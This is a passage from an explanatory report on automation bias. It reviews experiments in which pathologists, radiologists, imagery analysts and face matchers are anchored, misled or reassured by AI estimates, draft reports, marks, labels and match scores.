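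This weight is also close to what the AI's accuracy seems to have justified. The AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 readings and further from it in 234, which suggests that the two were about equally accurate, although a few very large errors would make the AI less accurate than the count implies. The average error fell by about 17% with AI. If the two had been equally accurate and independent, averaging their estimates would have cut it by about 29%, so they probably tended to go wrong on the same images, or the AI was less accurate than the count suggests.

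Rosbach and colleagues found that experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was more accurate than their own and 0.30 when it was not. They take the 0.30 as a sign that the experts could not fully disregard poor advice, though the experts had no certain way to tell which advice was poor.

As with hurried face matching, the experts' greater reliance on the AI under the countdown may have been justified, because their own errors grew and the AI's did not. If 0.5 was the right weight to give the AI's estimate without the countdown, the increase in the experts' own error from 13.55 to 15.29 points would make the right weight about 0.56 with it. The weight they actually gave the estimate rose by about the same amount, from 0.41 to 0.48. Insufficient adjustment would also produce an increase, since people in a hurry have less time to move away from the anchor. The experiment does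 not show which explanation is correct.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a version of the weight that always lies between 0 and 1, reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up the four bands of experience, or by 0.18 from the lowest to the highest. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimate also moved slightly less. Those who were more confident after seeing the AI's estimate had moved more, but this may only mean that people feel surer of an estimate when someone else's is similar.

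### Smaller errors, overturned judgements

Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of the 25% threshold. Experts switched to the AI's side in 67 readings. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of them and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38.

Two invented images show how this can happen even when the average error falls. In both, the expert gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. In the first image, 70% of the cells are tumour cells. The expert initially estimates 50%, the AI's estimate is 74%, and the final estimate is 62%. The error shrinks from 20 points to 8, and every estimate is far above the threshold. In the second image, the true share is 22%. The expert initially estimates 20%, the AI's estimate is 40%, and the final estimate is 30%. The error grows from 2 points to 8, and the expert now wrongly considers the sample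 suitable for sequencing. The average error over the two images still falls from 11 points to 8.

A wrong decision of this kind can matter more to the patient than a large error elsewhere on the scale. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may trust a test that then misses a mutation. But the 67 switches do not show that decisions at the threshold became worse overall, because experts may also have changed sides when the AI agreed with their first answer.

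Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, meaning that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 readings. This understates how often wrong advice succeeded when it had the chance. It could overturn a correct judgement only when the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, which was probably not the case in most of the readings. If, for illustration, the AI was wrong on five of the 20 images and experts working alone were right 80% of the time regardless of the image, 112 readings would have met both conditions, and 38 of 112 is 34%.

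The same assumptions give 84 readings in which the expert was wrong at first and the AI was right. Experts switched in 29 of these, or 35%. In this illustration, experts switch at the same rate whether the AI is right or wrong. They change more correct judgements than wrong ones only because more of their first judgements were correct. So the counts of 38 and 29 do not mean that bad advice was more persuasive than good advice.

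Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% rate falls within the 6% to 11% range found in earlier medical studies, and they take this as a sign that the bias is robust. This is weak evidence, because the rate depends on how often the AI in each study was wrong. They also argue that time pressure made the overturned judgements worse. The average error was 27.8 points for the 19 overturned judgements made with the countdown and 19.4 points for the 19 made without it. With so few readings and such widely varying errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

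### What a second unaided reading would have shown

Every expert read the images first without AI and then with it. No group read them twice without AI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI from the changes that occur whenever people repeat an estimate.

Those changes could be large. Suppose that an expert's estimates for an image with less than 25% tumour cells vary around 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If each estimate varies independently, 31% of the expert's correct first judgements would be followed by a second estimate on the wrong side of the threshold, even without AI. Whenever the AI's estimate was also on the wrong side, the analysis would count this as the AI overturning a correct judgement. Some of the 29 corrections could also have come from this kind of variation.

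Repetition also affects the regression weights. A second unaided estimate would still tend to be high where the AI's estimate was high, because both depend on how many tumour cells are in the image. A regression would therefore give the AI some weight even if the expert had never seen its output. Suppose the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the expert and the AI each make independent errors with a standard deviation of 18. If the expert's second error is unrelated to the first, the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate each get a weight of 0.40. If half of the variance in the expert's error carries over from the first reading to the second, the weights are 0.70 for the expert and 0.20 for the AI. Part of the observed 0.44 may therefore not be due to seeing the AI's estimate. Repetition could also inflate the difference between the weights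 for good and poor advice, since a fresh estimate will usually be closer to whichever of the two earlier estimates was closer to the truth.

The measure of reliance that always lies between 0 and 1 also ignores the direction of the change. If an expert first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and then says 30%, the expert has moved away from the advice, and the ordinary weight is −0.5. The measure limited to 0–1 gives 0.25, the same value as if the expert had moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's estimate.

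The experiment had no control group that read the images twice without AI. Such a group would have shown how much weight the regression assigns to an AI estimate that readers never saw, how many judgements cross the threshold without AI input, and how much accuracy improves with practice. Subtracting these from the observed results would give the effect of seeing the AI's number. That effect is unlikely to be zero, because anchoring appears reliably in other tasks, but its size can't be determined from this experiment.

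### Draft reports as anchors

Some AI systems write a draft report for the radiologist to edit. The draft contains words and grades instead of a single number, but it can anchor the radiologist's judgement in the same way. Radiologists knew of a similar problem before AI. RSNA describes "diagnostic momentum", in which readers uncritically adopt a diagnosis from an earlier report or referral. Sánchez also raises the concern that fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than the underlying output warrants, but found no study that had tested this directly.

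*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment. Eight residents and medical students reported on 35 chest X-rays from intensive care three times: in free text, with a template that listed possible findings and grades of severity, and with the same template already filled in by an AI model. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the majority vote of six experts, using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

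| | Free text | Template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts, novices | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with experts, trained residents | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Seconds per X-ray, all readers | 88 | 37 | 25 |
| Seconds looking at the X-ray, novices | 28.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |
| Seconds looking at the X-ray, trained residents | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

The AI alone scored 0.81, so readers moved toward its output without fully adopting it. The researchers had introduced it as a work in progress that could make mistakes, and six of the eight readers said they had little trust in it. Anchoring predicts a partial shift like this, even toward a source that most readers distrust. Khoobi and colleagues suggest that the readers fell short of 0.81 because they were reluctant to follow algorithms, which also fits the result. Either way, the shift made these readers more accurate.

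The four novices' scores also became almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.01 compared with 0.06 when they filled in the template themselves. Anchoring to the same draft should make scores converge, but so should being right more often. The novices also looked at the X-ray for about half as long when the template was already filled in, which is more worrying. But this difference was not statistically significant, and practice may have contributed because all readers used the three methods in the same order on the same X-rays.

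The template without AI could also anchor readers, because it set every finding to "none" or "normal" until the reader changed it. Novices did equally well with this template and with free text, so the default did no obvious harm. But comparing the last two columns means comparing one possible anchor with another.

Drafts that contain errors are the critical test of anchoring, and *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that included some. Three readers, two of them residents, reported on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader edited a simulated AI draft for half of the scans and a standard template describing a normal chest for the other half. The researchers used the language model GPT-4 to write the drafts from the original radiologists' reports, and added one to three errors to half of them. The drafts reduced the median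 reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. The signed reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors with the drafts and 0.38 with the template, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small, with about 8 errors in 30 reports compared with 11 in 29, and only about 15 of the reports began with a faulty draft. The sound drafts were also unusually good because they came from finished human reports, and they could have prevented enough errors to hide those that the faulty drafts caused. The share of planted errors that remained in the signed reports would measure anchoring more directly. Several of the researchers work part-time for a company that develops AI for radiology.

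The largest study, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), took place in ordinary practice. It compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists at a 12-hospital system reported using AI drafts with 11,980 reported before the drafts were introduced. Average documentation time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had begun as AI drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports made with drafts and 16 of the earlier ones.

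These radiologists clearly checked the drafts before signing them, making about 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for a typical chest X-ray and about 63 for other X-rays. But unchanged average accuracy does not rule out anchoring by the faulty drafts. The reviewers were judging finished reports, so a plausible error in the text could have anchored them too.

Errors in drafts are common enough for this to matter. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports. If drafts miss about as much as radiologists do, using them could have an average effect close to zero even if each draft strongly influences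 its reader.

A second human check may not remove that influence. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), some junior radiologists edited AI drafts of chest X-ray reports while others wrote their own, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before the hospital issued them. At least three experts preferred the AI-assisted version in 52.7% of comparisons. But if a junior radiologist leaves an AI error in the draft, the senior radiologist sees it as part of a colleague's report, which is how diagnostic momentum begins.

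Asking readers whether an AI draft misled them is a poor substitute for planting errors in the draft, because readers who noticed they were being misled would probably have corrected for it. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports that AI drafts cut the average time for interpreting and reporting a CT scan from 26 to 13 minutes. Its evidence on bias includes a survey in which radiologists rated the statement that the AI had not biased them toward wrong conclusions.

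The influence of AI drafts may also change as readers get used to them. *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, in Radiology Business, describes an experiment in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays and approved a growing share of the AI reports without edits. The researchers attribute this to growing confidence, which may have been justified, but complacency would also increase unedited approvals.

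## Targets the AI leaves unmarked

Wrong marks and anchors are visible on the screen, but readers also draw conclusions from the absence of marks. A system that marks only what looks suspicious leaves many images unmarked. A reader who misses a target because the AI didn't mark it makes an omission error. The question is how much to trust an unmarked image, since some trust is reasonable.

In the German screening population, 62 of every 10,000 women have cancer. A system with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would mark about 56 of them and leave six unmarked, along with 8,944 women without cancer. The chance that a mammogram shows cancer is one in 161 before anyone looks at it, and about one in 1,440 if the AI has left it unmarked.

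With this system, a missing mark is nine times as common on cancer-free images as on images with cancer, so a reader should want more evidence before recalling a woman whose mammogram has no mark. The reader in the signal detection example, whose *d*′ is 2, should raise the criterion by ln(9)/2, from 1 to 2.1. This would spare about 1,260 women a false alarm, but the reader would find only 46% of the unmarked cancers instead of 84%, missing about two more. Even a reader who weighs the missing mark correctly will therefore miss more of the unmarked cancers than they would have without the AI, so a drop in sensitivity on those images does not prove bias.

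This calculation, like the earlier ones, treats the AI's errors as independent of the reader's, but the targets that software misses tend to be harder to see. In the chest X-ray study *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software*, the software found 93% of distinct lesions but only 50% of obscure ones. Still, at least one human reader found 12 of the 13 lesions that the software missed.

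### How a missing mark leads to a miss

A missing mark can make the reader stricter, as in the calculation, so that they see a tumour but decide it is not suspicious enough. It can also shorten the search, so that they never look at the part of the image where the tumour is. If the AI has marked something else on the same image, that mark can draw the reader's eyes away from the tumour.

According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, US rules for older mammography software did not allow radiologists to disregard a finding because the software had left it unmarked. This helps with a spot the radiologist has already noticed, but not with one the radiologist never looked at.

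Radiologists have long known about satisfaction of search, in which a reader who has found one abnormality becomes less likely to find a second in the same image. *Why we still miss breast cancers* similarly notes that when a mammogram has several findings, they can draw attention away from smaller but important ones. An AI mark could cause satisfaction of search by supplying the first finding. A reader who rejects a wrong mark and goes back to a full search has only lost some time, but one who accepts it may feel finished with the image.

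People who concentrate on one kind of target can also miss another. Conti and colleagues describe an experiment in which 24 radiologists looked for lung nodules on CT scans. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. Conti and colleagues suggest that AI could help by highlighting every anomaly it detects, but software trained only on nodules would probably leave the gorilla unmarked.

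In the first of Kunar's mammogram experiments, volunteers missed the fewest cancers when a box surrounded the cancer, more when the box was somewhere else, and the most when there was no box. Their criterion for reporting a cancer was also strictest without a box. These results may not mean that a missing box does more harm than a misplaced one, because the volunteers only had to say whether a cancer was present. Someone who mistook the contents of a misplaced box for a cancer would have answered "present" and been credited with finding the real one.

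A stricter measured criterion also does not prove that people looked at the cancer and rejected it. Researchers calculate the criterion from the shares of targets found and false alarms, and they count a target that nobody looked at as a "no". If the reader in the signal detection example keeps the same criterion but stops before reaching one target in five, the share of targets found falls from 84% to 67%. With false alarms still at 16%, the usual formulas give a *d*′ of 1.45 and a criterion 0.28 above the halfway point. A shorter search therefore shows up partly as a stricter criterion, which is one reason to record where people look.

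### When targets are rare

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Kunar cites an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people used a much stricter criterion for reporting one, with an average shift of 1.8 times the typical spread between people, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed. There was no reliable difference between novices and professionals. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because shifts were larger in smaller studies, a common sign of publication bias, and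 more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. When nearly every image has no target, this feedback keeps showing people that "no" is usually right. Radiologists and luggage screeners get little or no immediate feedback, so Caruso and colleagues warn that some laboratory experiments may overstate the effect.

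Radiologists in hospitals do miss more cancers when cancer is rare, though. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast-screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. According to Kunar, radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the screening service and a much smaller share of the same cancers in a set where half of the cases had cancer.

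AI sorting changes how rare targets are in each reader's pile. The table shows an invented example with 10,000 women, 40 of whom have cancer.

| Pile | Women | Cancers | One cancer in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sorting | 10,000 | 40 | 250 women |
| Lowest AI scores | 5,000 | 2 | 2,500 women |
| Middle scores | 4,000 | 6 | 667 women |
| Highest scores | 1,000 | 32 | 31 women |

Removing the easy images would not cure the low-prevalence effect. If software cleared the lowest pile without human reading, the readers would find 38 cancers among the remaining 5,000 women, or 0.76% instead of 0.4%. In an editorial quoted by Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, Wolfe points out that removing half of the examinations can at most double the prevalence, which leaves cancers very rare.

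If someone still reads the lowest-scoring pile, as the German radiologists did with examinations tagged "normal", the change is much greater. In the example, cancer is ten times rarer in that pile than before sorting, and a radiologist who reads 5,000 of these mammograms will see two cancers. The tag and the rarity both encourage a stricter criterion. The AI's errors may also do more harm when cancer is this rare. In experiments by Drew and colleagues, which Kunar summarises, incorrect cues impaired people's performance more when targets were rare.

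### Fourteen cancers the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how missing marks affect experienced readers. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 mammograms while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Six weeks later, they read them again with a commercial AI system, which marked every region it scored 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was often wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in 14. It was right about the other 32, of which 26 had cancer.

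| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity where the AI missed the cancer | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity where the AI raised a false alarm | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second where the AI missed the cancer | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length of a fixation where the AI raised a false alarm | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

(A fixation is a moment when the eyes rest on one place.) Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found about ten without the AI and five or six with it.

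In this test set, a negative AI result was no reason for reassurance. The AI found nothing in 20 cases, and 14 of those women (70%) had cancer, compared with 65% of the women it flagged. A reader who assumed that the software was performing as it would in ordinary screening would trust it too much. As with other staged errors, the result does not show how many cancers readers miss this way in routine screening, but something similar could happen there after an update to the software or the scanner. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that readers who are used to good AI output might overlook a change in its performance.

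Surprisingly, these readers recalled fewer healthy women when the AI made wrong marks, whereas wrong marks led residents looking at brain scans to raise more false alarms. Clauser credits the judgement of experienced radiologists. The suspicion scores may also have helped. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three regions, two with a score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a false positive without AI, and two did with it. A score of 10% may reassure a reader who already finds the spot worrying, even though the researchers count the mark as a false alarm.

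Readers may also have become more reluctant to recall women in general. In signal detection terms, the fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39% matches a rise of 0.83 in the criterion, the threshold for recall, and the rise in specificity from 21% to 39% matches a rise of 0.53. As in the tumour cell experiment, nobody read the images twice without AI, so the second round itself may have made readers more cautious. A general rise of 0.53 would have lowered sensitivity on the 14 missed cancers from 71% to 51%, so the missing marks would explain only 12 of the 32 percentage points lost. However, if readers found both missing marks and low scores reassuring, the AI could account for the entire drop.

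The reader study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found a similar pattern. With AI support, sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%, as expected if readers applied a stricter criterion. The average time for two radiologists to read an examination also fell, from 21 to 13 seconds, so shorter searches may also have contributed.

### Did the readers look less?

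Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. In AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane agrees that the eye-tracking data explain the misses.

The changes in eye movements look too small to explain a fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%. Readers made about 6% fewer fixations per second on images where the AI missed the cancer. In a rough model where each fixation has the same independent chance of revealing the cancer and reading time stays the same, 6% fewer fixations would lower sensitivity from 71% to 69%. Lowering it to 39% would take about 60% fewer. The other measured change, in the length of fixations, may not concern these images. Taib and colleagues' conference abstract reports it for the AI's false alarms, although AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers.

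The rough model ignores where people look. Readers could have made nearly as many fixations but placed fewer on the tumour. The best test would be to check whether the readers who missed a cancer had looked at it. If most had, they must have failed to recognise the tumour or decided not to report it. Otherwise, their search was inadequate. Judging only by the overall fixation rate, a stricter criterion explains the size of the drop better than reduced searching does.

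People can search less of an image and still get better results. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
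| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

The area under the curve is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen image with cancer a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen image without cancer. This measure and the time spent on the lesion clearly improved, while the changes in sensitivity, specificity and reading time could be due to chance. The radiologists covered about 14% less of the breast, a larger proportional change than in Taib's fixation rate, and still became more accurate. They first saw an overall category for each examination and had to click to see the marks, so they may have begun with their usual search.

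The two studies are compatible. Taib's readers did badly on cancers the AI had missed, whereas Gommers and colleagues report an average over all cancers. If the AI had left eight of the 75 cancers unmarked and the radiologists' sensitivity for those eight had been 32 percentage points lower, overall sensitivity would have dropped by only 3.4 points. Better detection of the marked cancers could easily have offset a drop of that size.

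Other evidence suggests that AI can shorten the search. Du-Crow and colleagues, whom Kunar cites, found that people who searched an image before software marked it covered less of the image than people who worked without software, presumably because they expected the marks to show them anything they had missed.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women, AI-supported screening did not miss more cancers overall than standard double reading. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Gains elsewhere more than offset any cancers that radiologists overlooked because the AI hadn't marked them.

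### Cooling towers, luggage and faces

Some of the best evidence from outside medicine comes from experiments for nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, describes two search tasks they used at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

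In the first task, volunteers looked for a letter T with a centred crossbar among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars. The researchers drew boxes that supposedly came from a computer model, and varied the model's accuracy from 50% to 95%. In a baseline experiment without boxes, volunteers answered correctly for 72% of images with a T and 90% of images without one.

Boxes improved overall accuracy even when the model was right only half the time, because correct boxes showed volunteers where to look and they could quickly reject wrong ones. But the more accurate the model was, the faster volunteers answered and the fewer of its errors they caught. Errors that left a T unmarked were the hardest to catch. Volunteers often missed more than half of those targets, compared with the 28% they missed when they had no boxes.

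Gastelum and colleagues explain this by saying that finding an unmarked target takes more effort than checking a false mark, because it means searching the whole image instead of looking at one object. Here, a shorter search seems a more likely cause of the misses than a change in criterion, because volunteers can usually recognise a T once they look at it closely. A change in criterion is more plausible with mammograms, where a shadow can remain ambiguous however long the reader looks.

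In the second task, participants searched photographs of real structures for the curved cooling towers found at many power plants, among smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. The simulated model was right 80% of the time. Novices, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, did worse with wrong output than with no output, whether the model had missed a tower or marked the wrong object. A small group of nuclear fuel specialists did no worse with wrong output than with none.

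These specialists did benefit when an image had no tower and the model correctly left it unmarked. This suggests that they took a missing box as evidence that there was no tower, so a missing box should also have misled them when there was one. The effect may have been too small to detect with so few people. Or they may have been hard to mislead because they knew exactly what a cooling tower looks like, while even experienced radiologists can be unsure about a tumour. Gastelum and colleagues chose the tasks to represent several kinds of work, including satellite image analysis, but neither task used satellite images.

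The evidence on luggage X-rays concerns the rarity of targets. Volunteers in Wolfe's experiment on rare targets did what *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* calls an artificial baggage screening task. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research that found US airport screeners also miss more targets when they are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts baggage screeners' miss rates as high as 95%, though that figure does not separate rarity from other causes. Wolfe's experiment varied how often a target appeared, not whether software had marked it. Screeners may well respond to a missing mark as mammogram readers do, but that needs a direct test.

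Face matching may be an exception to the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed more mismatched faces when mismatches were rare, but only if they were told after each pair whether they were right. A border officer who lets an impostor through will seldom find out, so the effect could be weaker at a border than in the laboratory.

A face recognition system that compares two photographs gives an answer for every pair, so it leaves no target unmarked. When the system searches a database and returns a list of candidates, the equivalent error is omitting the right person from the list. Searching the list more carefully will not reveal the omission, and the only correct response is to reject every candidate.

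## Confirmation bias: checking a match the AI has proposed

An analyst who finds a vehicle in an unmarked satellite image has to ask "What is this?" If software has already labelled the vehicle a missile launcher, the analyst is more likely to ask "Could this be a launcher?" The second question is easier to answer with a yes, because launchers share many features with ordinary heavy trucks.

Confirmation bias means seeking or overweighting evidence for a hypothesis already proposed. How strongly a feature suggests a launcher depends on how many times more common it is among launchers than among other vehicles. If 90% of launchers and 60% of heavy trucks look long and many-wheeled from above, seeing that shape should multiply the odds of a launcher rather than a heavy truck by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. An analyst checking for a launcher tends to notice that the shape fits and forget that most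 heavy trucks have it too.

A proposed match can even change how a reader judges the original image. Fingerprint examiners first decide whether a crime-scene mark is clear enough to compare. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim (2013), in *Cognitive and contextual influences in determination of latent fingerprint suitability*, found that examiners were more inclined to call a mark usable when they saw it beside a non-matching print than when they saw it alone.

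Contextual bias occurs when irrelevant information affects a judgement, such as when a suspect's confession influences a fingerprint comparison. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after they were told that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The bias seems to be stronger when images are difficult to compare. In the experiment reported in *A Biased Opinion*, DNA results swayed people's fingerprint judgements more as the prints became harder to match. AI systems can cause both biases at once, since some face recognition programs display a candidate's criminal record next to the match score.

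### Looking for other causes

The most relevant experiment on imagery analysts used no AI. In *Confirmation Bias in the Analysis of Remote Sensing Data* (2009), Lehner, Adelman and colleagues gave six problems to ten professional analysts at MITRE, a US research organisation. The analysts specialised in spectral images, which can reveal a material by the wavelengths of light it absorbs. Each problem came with a hypothesis, for example that there was oil on the water outside the protective wall around a storage tank. The evidence supported the hypothesis in three problems and contradicted it in the other three.

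Five of the analysts worked in their own way, and the other five filled in a template. For a suspected leak of ethylene glycol from a chemical plant, an analyst using the template lists the steps that would lead from the leak to the data: the leak puts the chemical in the water, the chemical absorbs certain wavelengths, and the sensor records the absorption. The analyst then looks for another possible cause at each step. The chemical might come from an earlier spill, the absorption might come from propylene glycol, which is a similar substance, or the sensor might be faulty.

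| | Without the template | With the template |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses accepted | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| False hypotheses accepted | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Alternative causes considered, per false hypothesis | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| Minutes per problem | 19 | 31 |

Analysts who used the template accepted true hypotheses as readily as those who did not, so it did not simply make them more sceptical. Treating each group's answers as a single reader's gives a *d*′ of about 0.9 without the template and 2.2 with it, though these figures are rough because there were so few answers. The groups differed most on the oil tank, where the correct answer was that the evidence went against the hypothesis. Four of the five analysts with the template gave that answer, and none of the five without it did.

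A colleague of Lehner's team suggested that analysts who accepted a false hypothesis were only being careful, since missing a chemical spill is worse than raising a false alarm. Lehner and colleagues reply that this explanation does not apply to every problem and does not account for why the template helped. The extra 12 minutes might explain some of the improvement, though. The analysts also had to answer "true" or "false" even when they thought the evidence favoured neither answer. On a separate rating scale, those without the template judged that the evidence favoured the false hypothesis in six of the 15 cases.

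The experiment compared two ways of checking a hypothesis. It did not measure how much harm comes from having one, because no group worked on the open question "What is this?" The result is relevant to AI because the analysts had no attachment to the hypotheses and received them as they would receive a label from detection software. Many still read contrary evidence as support, and more experienced analysts did no better.

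Lehner and colleagues ask for replication, and cite earlier research in which warning people about confirmation bias did not reduce it. Fuller training may work better. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues report that training helped analysts who forecast threats to a European country, although their work does not involve images.

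### "Same person" or "different people"

The simplest way to suggest a hypothesis to someone comparing two faces is to label the pair "same person" or "different people". Howard and colleagues tested such labels on 376 paid volunteers, and analysed the answers of 343 after excluding those who misjudged pairs of well-known celebrities. The volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs of photographs. Some saw no labels, and the rest saw every pair with a label attributed to either a computer or another person. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

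| Label | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | *d*′ | Criterion, from the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The differences in *d*′ could be due to chance, but the criterion clearly differed between the two labels. Volunteers needed less resemblance to accept a pair labelled "same person", as one would expect if they were checking whether the faces could match. Fysh and Bindemann had found a similar effect of labels in an earlier experiment and attributed it to distraction from the faces. Howard and colleagues reject that explanation because distraction should have lowered *d*′.

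The volunteers answered on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same. Their answers differed between the labels by an average of 0.39 of a step. Howard and colleagues describe the effect as a full step, but that applies only in the middle of the scale, where a label could turn "I am not sure" into "somewhat certain" of a match.

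This effect is small compared with what good advice would justify. With a *d*′ of about 1.3, a gap of 0.22 between the two criteria is right for a source that is correct about 54% of the time. The labels here were correct only half the time, so any gap was a mistake, but the volunteers had no way of knowing that. People who used a highly accurate system in the same way would give it too little weight, as the hurried face matchers did.

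Computer and human labels had almost identical effects, even though the volunteers were less likely to distrust computers. Of those asked about computers, 8% said they did not trust them to identify a person, compared with 18% of those asked about other people.

### Match scores and criminal records

When police search a database for an unknown face, they get several candidates and have to choose one or reject them all. Stewart and Kukucka, of Towson University, gave 149 members of the US public two such tasks. In each, participants compared a real surveillance image of a suspect with three similar faces the researchers had found online. As far as the researchers knew, all three candidates were innocent.

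In one task, each candidate had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84, and in the other, each had a personal detail. The researchers assigned both at random. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7, then said which candidate, if any, was the criminal.

| Random information | Average similarity rating | Share of those who chose a candidate |
|---|---|---|
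| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Past convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the US Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores affected how similar the faces looked to participants but not whom they chose. Of the 110 people who picked someone in that task, 38 chose the candidate scored 98, 35 the one scored 90, and 37 the one scored 84. Stewart and Kukucka had predicted that the highest score would attract the most choices. Perhaps participants partly copied the number when they rated similarity, then relied on the faces when they had to name a criminal. They may also have thought 84 was still a good match.

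The personal details had the opposite pattern, with a weaker effect on similarity ratings and a strong one on choices. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may sway people more than a number does, but the tasks differed in other ways. The faces were all White in the task with scores and all Black in the task with personal details. Most participants were White, and people find faces of another race harder to compare. Many participants also paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors in a six-item check on what they had just read. Another sign is that 22 people accused the man who was in prison at the time of the crime, possibly because they noticed "prison" and missed the date.

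A criminal record can be relevant to who committed a robbery, so some forensic specialists defend using context. But it has no bearing on whether two photographs show the same man. If a suspect's record multiplies the odds that he is guilty by five and the resemblance multiplies them by three, together they multiply the odds by 15. An examiner who lets the record influence the comparison may report a much stronger resemblance than the photographs support. A detective or jury that then weighs the record alongside the examiner's report counts it twice.

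### Fingerprint examiners and ranked lists

Fingerprint examiners also work from lists, which automated systems produce by comparing a crime-scene mark with a database. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) reports a test of how the order of the list affects examiners. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) gives a fuller account, with two further experiments.

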